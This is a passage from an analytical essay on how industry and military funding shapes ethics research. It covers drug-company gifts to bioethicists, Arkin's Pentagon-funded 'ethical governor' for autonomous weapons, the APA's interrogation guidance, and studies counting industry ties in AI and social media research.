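The evidence is mixed on whether the centre held these views before it took the money. Christopher wrote the 2011 article before the endowment began to support the post, but after the centre had accepted substantial gifts from Purdue that the article did not disclose. Christopher disclosed the chair in later work. To show that Purdue had simply selected people who already agreed with it, we would need the centre's statements on opioids from before its first gift, and the Center for Health Journalism's account does not cover that period.

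Selection and pressure may also work together. Munthe, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, commented during the Senate inquiry that a company gives money because it likes what someone is saying. As the recipient comes to depend on that support, saying anything else becomes harder. This pressure would make recipients slower to reconsider their views as evidence of harm accumulated, without any visible change of mind. Comparing how quickly sponsored and unsponsored pain ethicists revised their views as overdose deaths rose could reveal it.

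### Lilly and the Hastings Center

The clearest example of a sponsor punishing ethicists for their views involves a much smaller sum. In 2000 the *Hastings Center Report*, the journal of a leading bioethics institute, published a special issue about Prozac, Lilly's antidepressant. In it, the psychiatrist David Healy argued that makers of antidepressants marketed psychiatric illnesses to sell drugs. Other contributors thought Prozac worked well but disagreed about who should take it.

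Shortly afterwards Lilly ended its annual gift of $25,000 to the Hastings Center, citing the special issue, according to Elliott (2001) in *Pharma Buys a Conscience*. The gift had been the center's largest annual corporate donation. Elliott helped put the issue together and wrote one of its articles, so he is not a neutral source, but he describes a letter from Lilly that singled out Healy's article for criticism.

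The editors had published the articles anyway, so the money did not change what appeared in this issue. Some bioethicists found that encouraging. Others, according to Elliott, thought the problem was that editors faced such a choice at all, because some editor would eventually choose the money. Both reactions seem reasonable. Losing $25,000 did not silence the Hastings Center, but other institutes with corporate donors could see what a critical issue might cost them. Winkle's cancelled contracts in the heart-drug case were a similar warning.

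Later that year Healy lost a job offer from the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto after giving a lecture that raised concerns about Prozac and suicide. The centre had received $1.5 million from Lilly. It denied that the company had influenced its decision, and Elliott thought outsiders could never know whether it had. In *Lessons in Conflict of Interest*, the psychologist Coyne gives reasons to doubt the popular view that Lilly was behind the decision. The centre's managers had written that Healy's remarks were scientifically irresponsible, and when Healy settled his dispute with them, he announced that drug companies had played no role.

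Healy had interests of his own. He had testified against Lilly for families who blamed antidepressants for a death, and he had received support from Pharmacia, whose antidepressant competed with Prozac. Readers of the special issue learned nothing about his work as a witness. Coyne argues that critics of the industry can have undisclosed conflicts of interest too, and that bioethicists who made Healy a hero overlooked his.

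### Should journals publish industry-funded ethics?

Elliott came to think that journals should refuse bioethics articles paid for by industry. By 2005, Elliott could point to published articles funded by Lilly on recruiting homeless people for research, by the biotechnology company Geron on stem-cell research, and by antidepressant makers on placebo trials of mood-altering drugs. All the authors had disclosed their funding, but Elliott thought readers still could not know whether to trust them.

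Elliott's main argument is that society needs some people, such as judges, to have no financial stake in their decisions and to be seen to have none. He includes bioethicists because what credibility they have depends on people believing they are disinterested. The argument does not depend on showing that money changes anyone's conclusions, since a police officer who takes money to overlook a speeding offence has still accepted a bribe even after writing the ticket.

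The comparison with judges fits ethicists who sit on federal panels or approve research on patients better than it fits those who write articles. A judge's ruling binds people who may never read the reasons for it, and the same is nearly true of decisions by panels and review boards. An article binds nobody, and readers who distrust its author can examine the argument. Elliott's reasoning therefore supports strict rules for panels and review boards more strongly than it supports a ban in journals.

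Evan DeRenzo, an ethicist who charged a drug company by the hour, defended paid consulting by telling Elliott that "objectivity is a myth" and that everybody has some interest in how their work turns out. That is true, but it does not follow that all interests are equally harmful, and few people would accept the argument from a judge. Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics programme at the Wharton business school, also defended the practice. He compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, who are paid by their clients but need a reputation for integrity to stay in business.

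Elliott answered that other people can check an accountant's figures but have no comparable way to catch an ethicist who has changed sides for money. And concern for their reputation did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, even though other people could check their figures.

Commercial review boards come closest to the auditors' position. When Elliott was writing, companies paid them about $1,200 per study to decide whether a planned study treated its subjects ethically. A company that disliked one board's answer could go to another, and board members usually had no fixed term to protect them if they objected. But Elliott conceded that he knew of no evidence that these boards performed worse than the volunteer committees at universities and hospitals.

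The task force of Brody and colleagues endorsed paid consulting in 2002 on more practical grounds. It argued that bioethicists could influence companies only if they were "part of the dialogue", according to a passage from Elliott's *Not-So-Public Relations* that the blogger tommayo reproduced in 2003. Some consulting relationships last many years. Two academics who spoke alongside Lilly's staff at a 2013 conference had advised the company on bioethics for 15 years, according to *Pharma Issues at the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities Annual Meeting* (2013).

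Such advice may well prevent harm, but outsiders have great trouble finding out whether it does. Elliott wrote in the London Review of Books in 2002 that friends who consulted for companies assured him they had stopped unethical practices, but said confidentiality agreements kept them from giving examples. A company that wanted credit for listening to its ethicists could release them from those agreements for old cases. Without such disclosure, neither side can support its claims about what consultants achieve.

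In the same article, Elliott said he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised the industry that funded it. Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics [and Other Fables]*, a reply to his later work, gave a counterexample. Pfizer, which itself gave gifts to doctors, had funded a study in the *American Journal of Bioethics* that found such gifts from drug companies pervasive and unethical. BioEdge reported that the reply's author was Glenn McGee, the journal's founding editor.

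One such study refutes "never" but doesn't show whether sponsored articles usually favour their sponsors. McGee's better objection was that Elliott listed who had paid for articles without examining what the articles argued. The VERICC papers support this objection, because someone who knew only about the $1.8 million from Lilly would probably have guessed the papers' conclusions wrong.

McGee also argued that nobody in the field is free of financial conflicts of interest, since drug companies support the medical schools that employ most bioethicists, including Elliott. McGee considered religious and political money a greater danger. Drug companies' support for medical schools does show that a complete ban on industry money would be hard to define. But a company that helps fund a whole medical school has far less reason to expect a particular ethics paper in return than one that pays for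 the paper directly.

In the cases above, a ban in journals would have kept out the report on the PAINS Initiative. It would also have kept out the VERICC papers, whose conclusions did not favour the sponsor, but not the earlier publicity. Nor would it have affected the two employees of the Kansas City centre on the federal panel, or Lilly's decision to stop giving money to the Hastings Center.

### What authors have to disclose

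Bioethicists adopted formal rules on their own conflicts of interest later than the medical researchers they advised. By 2002 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, had called on bioethics centres to disclose their corporate ties and on bioethics journals to adopt conflict-of-interest policies, as Elliott reported in the London Review of Books.

The *Hastings Center Report* had no official conflict-of-interest policy when it accepted Healy's article. Its editor, Gregory Kaebnick, told Coyne in 2001 that Healy's conflict had prompted the journal to adopt one, but the journal did not tell its readers this. The *American Journal of Bioethics* already had a policy. In 2002 it revealed that Healy had violated that policy in a different article by not disclosing money from a drug company, and it decided to tighten its rules.

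The new policy at the *Hastings Center Report* soon met resistance from bioethicists. In June 2002, the journal published Brody and colleagues' guidelines on consulting, even though they wrote that they "felt no need" to name the companies they had worked for or the sums they had received. They did disclose that eight of the group's ten members had done the kind of consulting the guidelines covered.

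Disclosure is now routine in medical journals. Many use a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors report relevant ties from the previous three years and any support for the article itself. Practice in philosophy is less settled, so philosophers have petitioned their journals to require disclosure.

US law also requires drug and device companies to report what they pay to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the figures. The law does not cover payments to philosophers or ethics charities. Perrone could therefore use federal records to find out how much companies had paid one panel member, but the amounts they gave the member's employer remained largely private.

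Readers may learn little even from a complete disclosure. In a 2003 article, Healy listed ties to more than a dozen drug companies, including Lilly and Pharmacia. He also listed his work as an expert witness, for plaintiffs in five cases about antidepressants and for the defence in cases about LSD and electroconvulsive therapy. Coyne complained that the list did not show which ties were large or recent, and that readers might assume so many sponsors cancelled each other out. Disclosure forms that focus on an author's own income can also miss gifts to the author's employer, such as those Christopher's 2011 article did not mention. A more useful disclosure in an ethics paper would state how much the interested company had paid the author or the author's institution, when it had paid, and whether it had suggested the paper's question.

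## Documented cases: ethics work paid for by armed forces

In 2006 the US Defense Department awarded Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, $290,000 over three years for a project called "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous Systems Deployment". Georgia Tech announced in *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006) that Arkin would give armed robots "an artificial conscience" and make "a fundamental contribution toward the deployment" of robotic weapons.

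So the project aimed at deployment from the start. The proposal was Arkin's own, and he had already spent twenty years on autonomous systems, many of them military, so the Pentagon seems to have selected a researcher already working in this area rather than persuaded him to change course. But he also had other defence funding to lose. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014), a talk to a defence industry audience, lists past funding from DARPA, the Army and the Navy, as well as consulting for Lockheed Martin.

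### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's *ethical governor* is software that checks a weapon's decision to fire against a list of constraints before the weapon shoots. The laws of war and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when troops may shoot) determine which attacks are forbidden, and the rules of engagement and the mission determine which are obligatory. The weapon may fire only if no constraint forbids the attack and some order requires it.

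*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes a governor that blocks or changes a planned attack if it breaks a constraint. The governor then prompts the planning software to find another course of action and alerts the human operator. The operator can override the governor, either to allow an attack it has blocked or to stop one it has allowed. A separate program imitates guilt and changes the robot's later behaviour after a violation.

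One of Arkin's example scenarios comes from a 2006 news story about US forces who declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. If the list contained a rule against attacking funerals, the governor would block the strike even though the targets were enemy fighters. But another part of the system would first have to identify the gathering as a funeral.

Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation, with a virtual drone. Arkin called the work "baby-steps" and said it was nowhere near ready for use in the field.

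### Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons starts from how badly people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a 2006 Army survey in Iraq in which about 10 percent of the American soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, for example by kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

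A robot would have several advantages over these soldiers. It would not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire when unsure of a target. It would feel no anger or fear, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It might also avoid forcing new evidence to fit an expectation, an error that Arkin thinks contributed to the US Navy shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes. Arkin expects robots to behave better than people, though not perfectly, and thinks that if they do behave better, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

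The argument compares how robots and soldiers would behave in the same battle, but robots could also change how many battles there are. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in two of every 100 engagements and robots in one of every 100. If robots made fighting so cheap that a country fought 300 engagements instead of 100, wrongful deaths would rise from two to three.

Arkin's own research gives some support to this worry. Half of the project was an opinion survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), 69 percent of respondents thought that robots would make wars easier to start, and 56 percent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. Respondents were typically young, well-educated Western men who liked technology, so the figures don't describe public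 opinion, but such a sample should have been friendlier to robots than most people are.

Arkin reported these awkward results to his sponsor and published them, which is evidence against simple suppression. But the results did not change how he described the survey's purpose. In 2006 he said the project would let the military "judiciously determine the most effective and appropriate usage" of such robots. The 2009 report has almost the same wording, even though most respondents had rejected the most controversial use. He may have merely copied the phrase from the proposal, but it still describes the survey as guidance on how to use the robots.

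### Objections and replies

Noel Sharkey, a British professor of AI and robotics, doubts that machines could follow the laws of war. In Sharkey (2012), *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, he points out that the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which does not help a programmer. Arkin's governor has no sensors and would rely on recognition systems that others have yet to build. Arkin also lists telling fighters from civilians as an unsolved problem. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported large gaps in robot perception, including that the range sensors on ground robots could not distinguish a bush from a rock. Perception has improved enormously since then, so this part of the case against Arkin has weakened the most.

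Better sensors would not solve what Sharkey calls the hard problem of proportionality, the rule that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can help choose a bomb that would kill 50 children at a school instead of 200. Someone still has to decide whether the target is worth any children's lives, and Sharkey thinks only an accountable human commander should decide that.

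Sharkey also objects to calling a robot "ethical" or "humane". If the law forces a negligent care-home owner to install a thermostat, nobody would call the thermostat ethical. The wording matters for commissioned ethics research because a name like "ethical governor" could make a weapon seem acceptable before anyone has shown that the governor works.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes more to Arkin, agreeing in *Robots and respect* (2016) that robots could attack lawfully in some narrow settings where civilians are rare. But he thinks Arkin's standard, that robots do better than soldiers, assumes that only consequences matter. He argues that people owe even their enemies a kind of respect, and that sending a machine to choose whom to kill fails to show it. He admits that this argument is strongest if we think of the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, whether its use is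 disrespectful depends partly on convention. He still considers the argument strong enough to support a ban.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, also thinks that better performance would not settle the matter. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argues that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a person has weighed it, much as a criminal trial needs a human judge.

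Arkin replies that he wants to use these weapons only in narrow circumstances, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, and alongside soldiers rather than in place of them. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. He calls a ban premature and probably unenforceable, but he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards and says he is "not averse" to banning them outright. These positions are surprising because the Army had paid him to make deployment possible, and a moratorium would have delayed it.

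The critics have commitments too. Sharkey, Sparrow and Asaro helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. They took up that cause because they already held these views, and selection works the same way among researchers funded by a sponsor.

Military funding did not persuade most academics to support autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller (2016), who defended the weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, said that most writers opposed them. A funded minority can still have a large influence on policy, because people who want to defend a weapon need only one expert to cite. Sharkey noticed that Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two law professors arguing against a ban, had written of leading roboticists working on software to obey the laws of war but cited only one, Arkin.

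### Did the argument reach the United Nations?

Arkin had many opportunities to present his argument to officials. His final report to the Army lists 26 talks, including one to an Army Science Board study on armed robots and another at a workshop held by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In May 2014 he debated Sharkey at the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

The Defense Science Board's 2012 report cited Arkin but concluded, in a passage Sharkey quotes, that treating machines as moral reasoners distracts from writing good rules of engagement. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, wrote on HuffPost that the Pentagon did not appear to endorse ethical governors. Arkin seems to have thought the same. In his 2014 talk, he listed the military's motives for developing robots, such as needing fewer soldiers and suffering fewer casualties, and noted that reducing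 ethical violations "does not yet appear anywhere".

Three years later, American diplomats were making a case much like his. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper for the UN talks, argued that autonomy could help armed forces follow the laws of war. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) gave examples of weapons that could spare civilians and urged other countries to encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it.

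The closest match with Arkin's arguments is on self-defence. His first argument for robots is that they need not shoot to protect themselves. The 2018 paper similarly says that robots can keep soldiers out of danger, which gives commanders time to avoid harming civilians, but its footnote for this point cites an Army strategy for robotic systems. Neither paper mentions Arkin, and the 2018 paper's sources are mostly weapons fact sheets, news stories and military documents.

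In the 2017 paper, the diplomats also rejected the idea behind the governor. They said the law requires people, not weapons, to judge whether an attack is legal, though a weapon's ability to do so could be a useful extra. In the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), they said the key issue was ensuring that machines carry out what commanders intend.

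The available documents show that American officials had heard Arkin's argument and that the government later made a similar one, but not that the first led to the second. Diplomats could easily have reached it from the history of guided bombs, which the 2018 paper discusses at length. Arkin points out that Human Rights Watch had already called the use of precision weapons in cities a moral imperative. Sherman (2022), in *Fighting in the Future Tense*, explains American policy as the result of a clash between international norms and those of the world's security establishments, without giving funded ethics a central role. To trace any influence, a historian would need drafts of the UN papers or interviews with the people who wrote them.

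Whatever its origin, the United States used the argument that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians to shift the question from whether to ban them to how to benefit from them. The US paper *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) described how to get humanitarian benefits from the technology as one of the principal challenges before the UN group. Another US paper, *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), proposed that the group begin by cataloguing ways the technology could reduce risks to civilians. Even an accurate catalogue might leave less time for discussing a ban.

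### The Navy's two ethics programmes

The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, has paid for both a broad study of robot ethics and a narrower engineering programme. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) wrote the broad study, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). According to a Cal Poly press release (2009), it covered just-war theory, legal responsibility, accidental deaths, the spread of robotic weapons to other countries and rights for robots. The range of topics suggests that the Office wanted more than reassurance.

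The researchers were free to conclude that the robots should not be built, but they started from what they called a "presumptive case" for deploying them, partly because robots could save soldiers' lives. That presumption could be overturned, but it put the burden of proof on opponents. A study of the same topics could have started with a presumption against machines that choose whom to kill, which would have required the military to justify each use. The researchers did seek out disagreement, and thanked both Arkin and Asaro for discussing the work with them.

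In 2014 the same office awarded $7.5 million to researchers at several universities. Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics* reported that they would explore how to build "a sense of right and wrong and moral consequence" into autonomous robots. The researchers could conclude that the task was impossible or that a particular design did not work, but their question did not cover whether the Navy should want such robots. That is normal for an engineering grant. The robots did not have to be weapons, and Pentagon policy at the time did not let fully autonomous machines use lethal force.

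The sums are hard to compare because the 2014 money went to several teams and paid for building and testing software, which costs more than writing a report. Even so, a sponsor that spends millions on how to make robots moral and much less on whether to build them will get more papers on the first question.

The Pentagon also pays for ethics research that could restrict its own conduct. Its Minerva Research Initiative, which funds social science, supported a project on soldiers as test subjects for brain-enhancing technologies. A presentation at the *Penn Symposium on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* (2021) set out the project's aims and noted that hardly anyone had studied how researchers might exploit soldiers' enthusiasm for enhancement. The project's four researchers later helped write an article on the subject. It warned of threats to soldiers' freedom of thought and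 to their mental and physical health, according to *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023).

That research could lead to stricter rules on consent or to the end of a particular experiment. The Pentagon may have found it easier to fund because American medicine already had rules to protect research subjects, including soldiers. No comparable set of rules covers the people a robot might attack.

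### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethics

The New Republic reported that DARPA requested $5 million in 2024 and $22 million for 2025 to fund ASIMOV, its programme to measure the ethical performance of autonomous weapons. The agency divided the work into small awards, and the winners included the arms manufacturers RTX (formerly Raytheon) and Lockheed Martin.

The team at the University of New South Wales and Arizona State University plans to quantify how ethically difficult a military task is and how well a given system performs it, in a project called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". The team includes lawyers, engineers, psychologists and biologists, ASU News reported.

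Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist who leads the project, told UNSW that international debate about autonomous weapons had so far stayed "at a level of generality". He called the attempt to assess particular systems a "sea change". The chance to assess particular systems is a good reason to take part, because a failed test might stop a weapon, which general principles rarely do, if the Pentagon agreed in advance to act on the result.

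In their announcements, the universities promise a benchmark but do not report one. Because DARPA expected to control publication, outsiders could not tell from a lack of public results whether the work had failed, succeeded or turned up something embarrassing.

Philosophers who spoke to *The New Republic* disagreed about whether the programme made sense. Asaro, who had not applied, said that people develop moral character by learning from their poor decisions, and that ethics "isn't quantitative". Asked if he worried that arms companies might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "I mean, they do anyway." A philosopher from a rejected team compared Raytheon's award to a headline from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

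Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who had also applied, feared that soldiers would justify a killing by saying the computer had told them to. Another applicant thought that, in theory, an AI could follow the law of armed conflict far more strictly than people do, which is close to Arkin's view. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, said it would be useful to find out whether a computer could capture ethics at all. Everyone the magazine interviewed was glad the military was at least considering the question.

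Several of these critics had competed for the contract and lost. Their willingness to take the money makes their reservations more credible, though losing can also bias people against the winner. Their comments show that people may apply for defence money without being enthusiastic about the sponsor's plans, but not what these critics would have said in public if they had won.

Evaluators can use a benchmark like ASIMOV's to reject a particular weapon, which the 2014 naval programme was not designed to do. The benchmark gives them no grounds to reject a whole class of weapons, because a manufacturer can improve a low-scoring product and try again. The result also depends on who sets the pass mark, since scores don't determine which failures are tolerable.

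### Principles the Pentagon wrote for itself

The Defense Innovation Board drafted the five principles behind ASIMOV in 2019, and the Pentagon adopted them in February 2020. The board was a panel of outside advisers chosen by the Pentagon and was then led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means people must exercise appropriate judgement, limit unintended bias, understand how a system works, test it for its intended uses and be able to switch it off.

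These requirements are sensible, and an unsafe weapon could fail any of them, but they don't cover whether a machine should select human targets at all. The board consulted widely, but an army's advisory body was never likely to recommend that the army do without a major new technology.

The principles gained some force in 2023, when the Pentagon wrote them into its directive on autonomous weapons, so developers had to take them into account along with the law. After the leadership changed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in January 2026. In it he called for realism in place of what he described as utopian ideas of responsible AI, and directed officials to write contracts that let the military use AI for any lawful purpose.

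That strategy need not contradict the five principles, but it reduces their influence. They were meant to guide choices that the law leaves open, and a contract for "any lawful use" settles those choices in the military's favour. Whatever their formal status, the principles now depend on officials who have signalled that they want fewer restrictions. Outside ethicists who relied on them as a fixed standard, as ASIMOV researchers were invited to do, were relying on something the sponsor could reinterpret.

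### The psychologists and the interrogators

The best evidence of a defence ministry shaping ethical judgement comes from the American Psychological Association, because investigators could read the e-mails. The case involved ethics guidance, not a research grant. The association wrote the guidance for its members, some of whom worked for the Defense Department.

In 2005, after reports that psychologists were helping interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, the American Psychological Association convened a task force on ethics and national security. Six of its nine voting members worked for, or had close ties to, the military or intelligence agencies. After one weekend of meetings in June, the task force concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on interrogations as long as they took no part in torture or other cruel treatment. The association's board approved the report within days. Jean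 Maria Arrigo, one of the three other voting members, later became a prominent critic of how the task force worked.

In 2014, after the journalist James Risen published new allegations, the American Psychological Association commissioned an investigation led by David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor. In *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) found that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials. The investigators concluded that the officials wanted loose guidance that would restrict the military no more than its own rules already did.

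In the e-mails, Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, privately discussed the guidance with Morgan Banks, an Army psychologist on the task force. The investigators concluded that the association's main motive was to please the Defense Department, an important employer of psychologists. They did not find that association officials knew of a programme of abusive interrogation, but thought the officials had reason to suspect abuse and avoided finding out more.

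The choice of members made a favourable answer likely before any discussion. During drafting, the department also had a say over the wording without other members knowing. Readers of the finished guidance would have seen a statement against torture and a list of members. They could have noticed the military ties, but not the private negotiations.

Banks, Behnke and three others named in the investigation reject its conclusions. They argue that the military had adopted rules against abusive interrogation by 2005, that the guidance supported those rules, and that Hoffman ignored evidence of this. If they are right about the rules, aligning the guidance with military policy looks much less troubling, because the policy itself would have protected detainees. Presenting guidance negotiated with the department as a profession's independent judgement would still have been improper.

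In 2017 the five sued Hoffman, his law firm and the association for defamation. A court in Washington, DC, dismissed the case in 2020 under a law that protects speech on public issues. A panel of appeal judges revived it in 2023, but the full appeal court set that decision aside in 2024 to rehear the case. Much of the appeal has been about whether the speech law is valid, which has no bearing on whether the investigators read the e-mails correctly.

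In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association faced the same question, and both told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon then said it would prefer to use psychologists, whose profession was more permissive. The comparison shows that refusal was a realistic option. It does not prove that the Pentagon's influence caused the difference between the professions, because doctors have a longer tradition of refusing any role that could harm a patient.

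The association had begun to reverse its position before Hoffman's investigation. In 2008 its members voted to bar psychologists from working at sites that violated international law, except on behalf of detainees or for an independent human rights group, and in 2013 it withdrew the task force's report. In August 2015, a month after Hoffman's findings came out, its governing council voted to bar psychologists from all national security interrogations, with only one vote against. By the end of that year the military had sharply reduced its use of psychologists at Guantánamo.

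## Counts of publications and funding ties in AI and social media research

Hoffman's investigators could read the American Psychological Association's e-mails, but outside researchers rarely get that kind of evidence about technology companies. Many therefore compile counts from public information about each paper's authors, funding, topic and citations. These counts can show how common industry ties are, how often authors disclose them and which topics companies support. Most do not record what the papers concluded, so, unlike comparisons of drug trials, they cannot show whether funding affects results.

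Campaigners and critics made some of the early counts. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017) accused Google of paying scholars millions of dollars for hundreds of papers that supported its policy interests. Google dismissed work by the campaign group behind that project because the group had received funding from Oracle, which stood to gain from hurting Google. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) replied that by making this objection, Google was accepting the critics' main point, that a funder's interests are a reason for suspicion.

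Abdalla and Abdalla studied how 14 large technology companies took part in academic debate about AI ethics. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an organiser who worked for one of these companies or recently had. They did not claim that the companies meant to distort research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had an author with financial ties to such companies.

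Industry ties are also common in AI research generally. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that more than a third of language processing papers in 2024 had at least one author from industry, compared with 27.65 percent for 2000 to 2024 as a whole. Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched almost 11,000 papers from three machine learning conferences for *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*. Of the papers written entirely by academics, 15 to 20 percent thanked a company in the acknowledgements. Only three of all the papers searched contained a conflict-of-interest statement. That probably has more to do with the conferences' rules than with the authors' honesty, since Hagendorff and Meding were urging conferences to start requiring such statements.

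### Half of the leading papers on social media

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, all of which require disclosure. The researchers searched public records for the articles' authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

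The researchers called a tie *disclosable* if an author had taken a company's money, worked for it or collaborated with its employees within the journal's reporting period. That period is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. They counted a paper as having a disclosable tie if at least one of its authors had one.

By this definition, 49 percent of the papers had a disclosable tie (95 percent interval 43 to 55). Only 20 percent showed any link to industry in the published article's author affiliations, competing-interests statement or acknowledgements. Among the 227 papers with an explicit declaration of no competing interests, 42 percent had a disclosable tie.

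The definition of a tie is broad, and the most common kind was collaboration. Someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee may never have received money from Microsoft. Counting a paper if any author has a tie also raises the total. Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had one, but if each author of a three-person paper independently has a 21 percent chance of a tie, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.79³, or 51 percent.

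The search probably missed a lot of money. For journal editors, Bak-Coleman and colleagues could compare public funding records with the editors' own CVs, and the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The search would also have missed most consulting fees, shares and unrestricted gifts. So the 49 percent includes some weak ties and omits some strong ones. Outsiders cannot check the individual cases because the researchers withheld the data to avoid identifying people.

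The researchers added up the years in which each author had funding from or collaborated with each company. The top 10 percent of authors accounted for 79 percent of the total. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie to a company. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, since companies would make their favoured researchers more productive. But companies may also seek out people who are already successful, and the data cannot show whether the ties or the success came first.

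O'Connor (2026) reports in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that some academics with industry funding or collaborators have called this research polemical and its comparison with tobacco unfair. O'Connor, one of the study's four authors, also co-led the petition for disclosure in philosophy journals, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), so she had a public position on disclosure. Two of the other authors belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, which they disclosed. Their connection to Microsoft suggests how hard it is to find researchers in this field with no ties at all.

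A funding tie does not show why someone holds a view, and people without one may still come under suspicion. The psychologist Candice Odgers has criticised a bestselling book that blames social media for harming children's mental health. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (Odgers, 2026), she wrote that Meta does not fund her research and had never approached her to shape what she says in public.

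### How half became four-fifths

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimated that 79.9 percent of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. They knew the names of 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34 percent of these editors had a disclosable tie, compared with 21 percent of authors. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers searched editors' CVs but not authors'. None of the published papers mentioned an editor's tie.

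Of the 295 papers, 194 had an author or editor with a known tie. Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had let the journals print their names, and 29.9 percent of those had a disclosable tie. The researchers assumed that each remaining paper had two reviewers and that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as named ones.

The chance that neither reviewer has a tie is then 0.701², or 49 percent, so about 51 of the other 101 papers should have at least one reviewer with a tie. Adding those to the 194 gives about 245 of 295 papers, or 83 percent. The published figure is slightly lower, so the exact calculation must differ in some detail.

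The estimate depends on whether the 82 named reviewers are typical. If only 10 percent of anonymous reviewers had ties, the estimate would be 72 percent, and if 40 percent did, it would be 88 percent. It is high in every case because the known ties of authors and editors already cover about two-thirds of the papers.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that at most one paper in five is likely to be independent of industry influence. That interpretation is more doubtful than their arithmetic. A reviewer who once worked with someone at Google may have had no effect on a paper about X, and may even have been its harshest critic. The 80 percent figure counts papers that industry had an opportunity to influence. It is a good reason to require editors and reviewers to disclose their industry ties, but it does not show that any influence occurred.

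### Misinformation and platform dynamics

Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped papers that cited the same earlier work to see whether industry ties were more common in some topics than in others. They found five clusters of 31 to 82 papers. In the clusters on mental health, social networks and political behaviour, industry ties were about as common as in the whole collection. They were more common in research on sharing misinformation, which often used experiments on why people pass on false headlines, and sparse in research on platform dynamics, which dealt more with the structure of networks and how they change.

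The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many papers as the platform cluster, though its papers received half as many citations on average. One would expect the larger number of papers from industrial distraction, since attention to users' mistakes draws attention away from the product.

Other explanations are plausible. Experimental psychologists and network modellers have different training, and companies may have had more contact with the psychologists. Misinformation is also a real problem that companies face pressure to address. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ties changed researchers' priorities or companies chose researchers whose priorities already suited them. They also did not compare the findings of tied and untied papers within a cluster.

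### Do AI companies neglect the risks of released products?

AI companies do much of the research on AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. An OpenAI model sorted the safety and reliability papers into eight categories by title and abstract.

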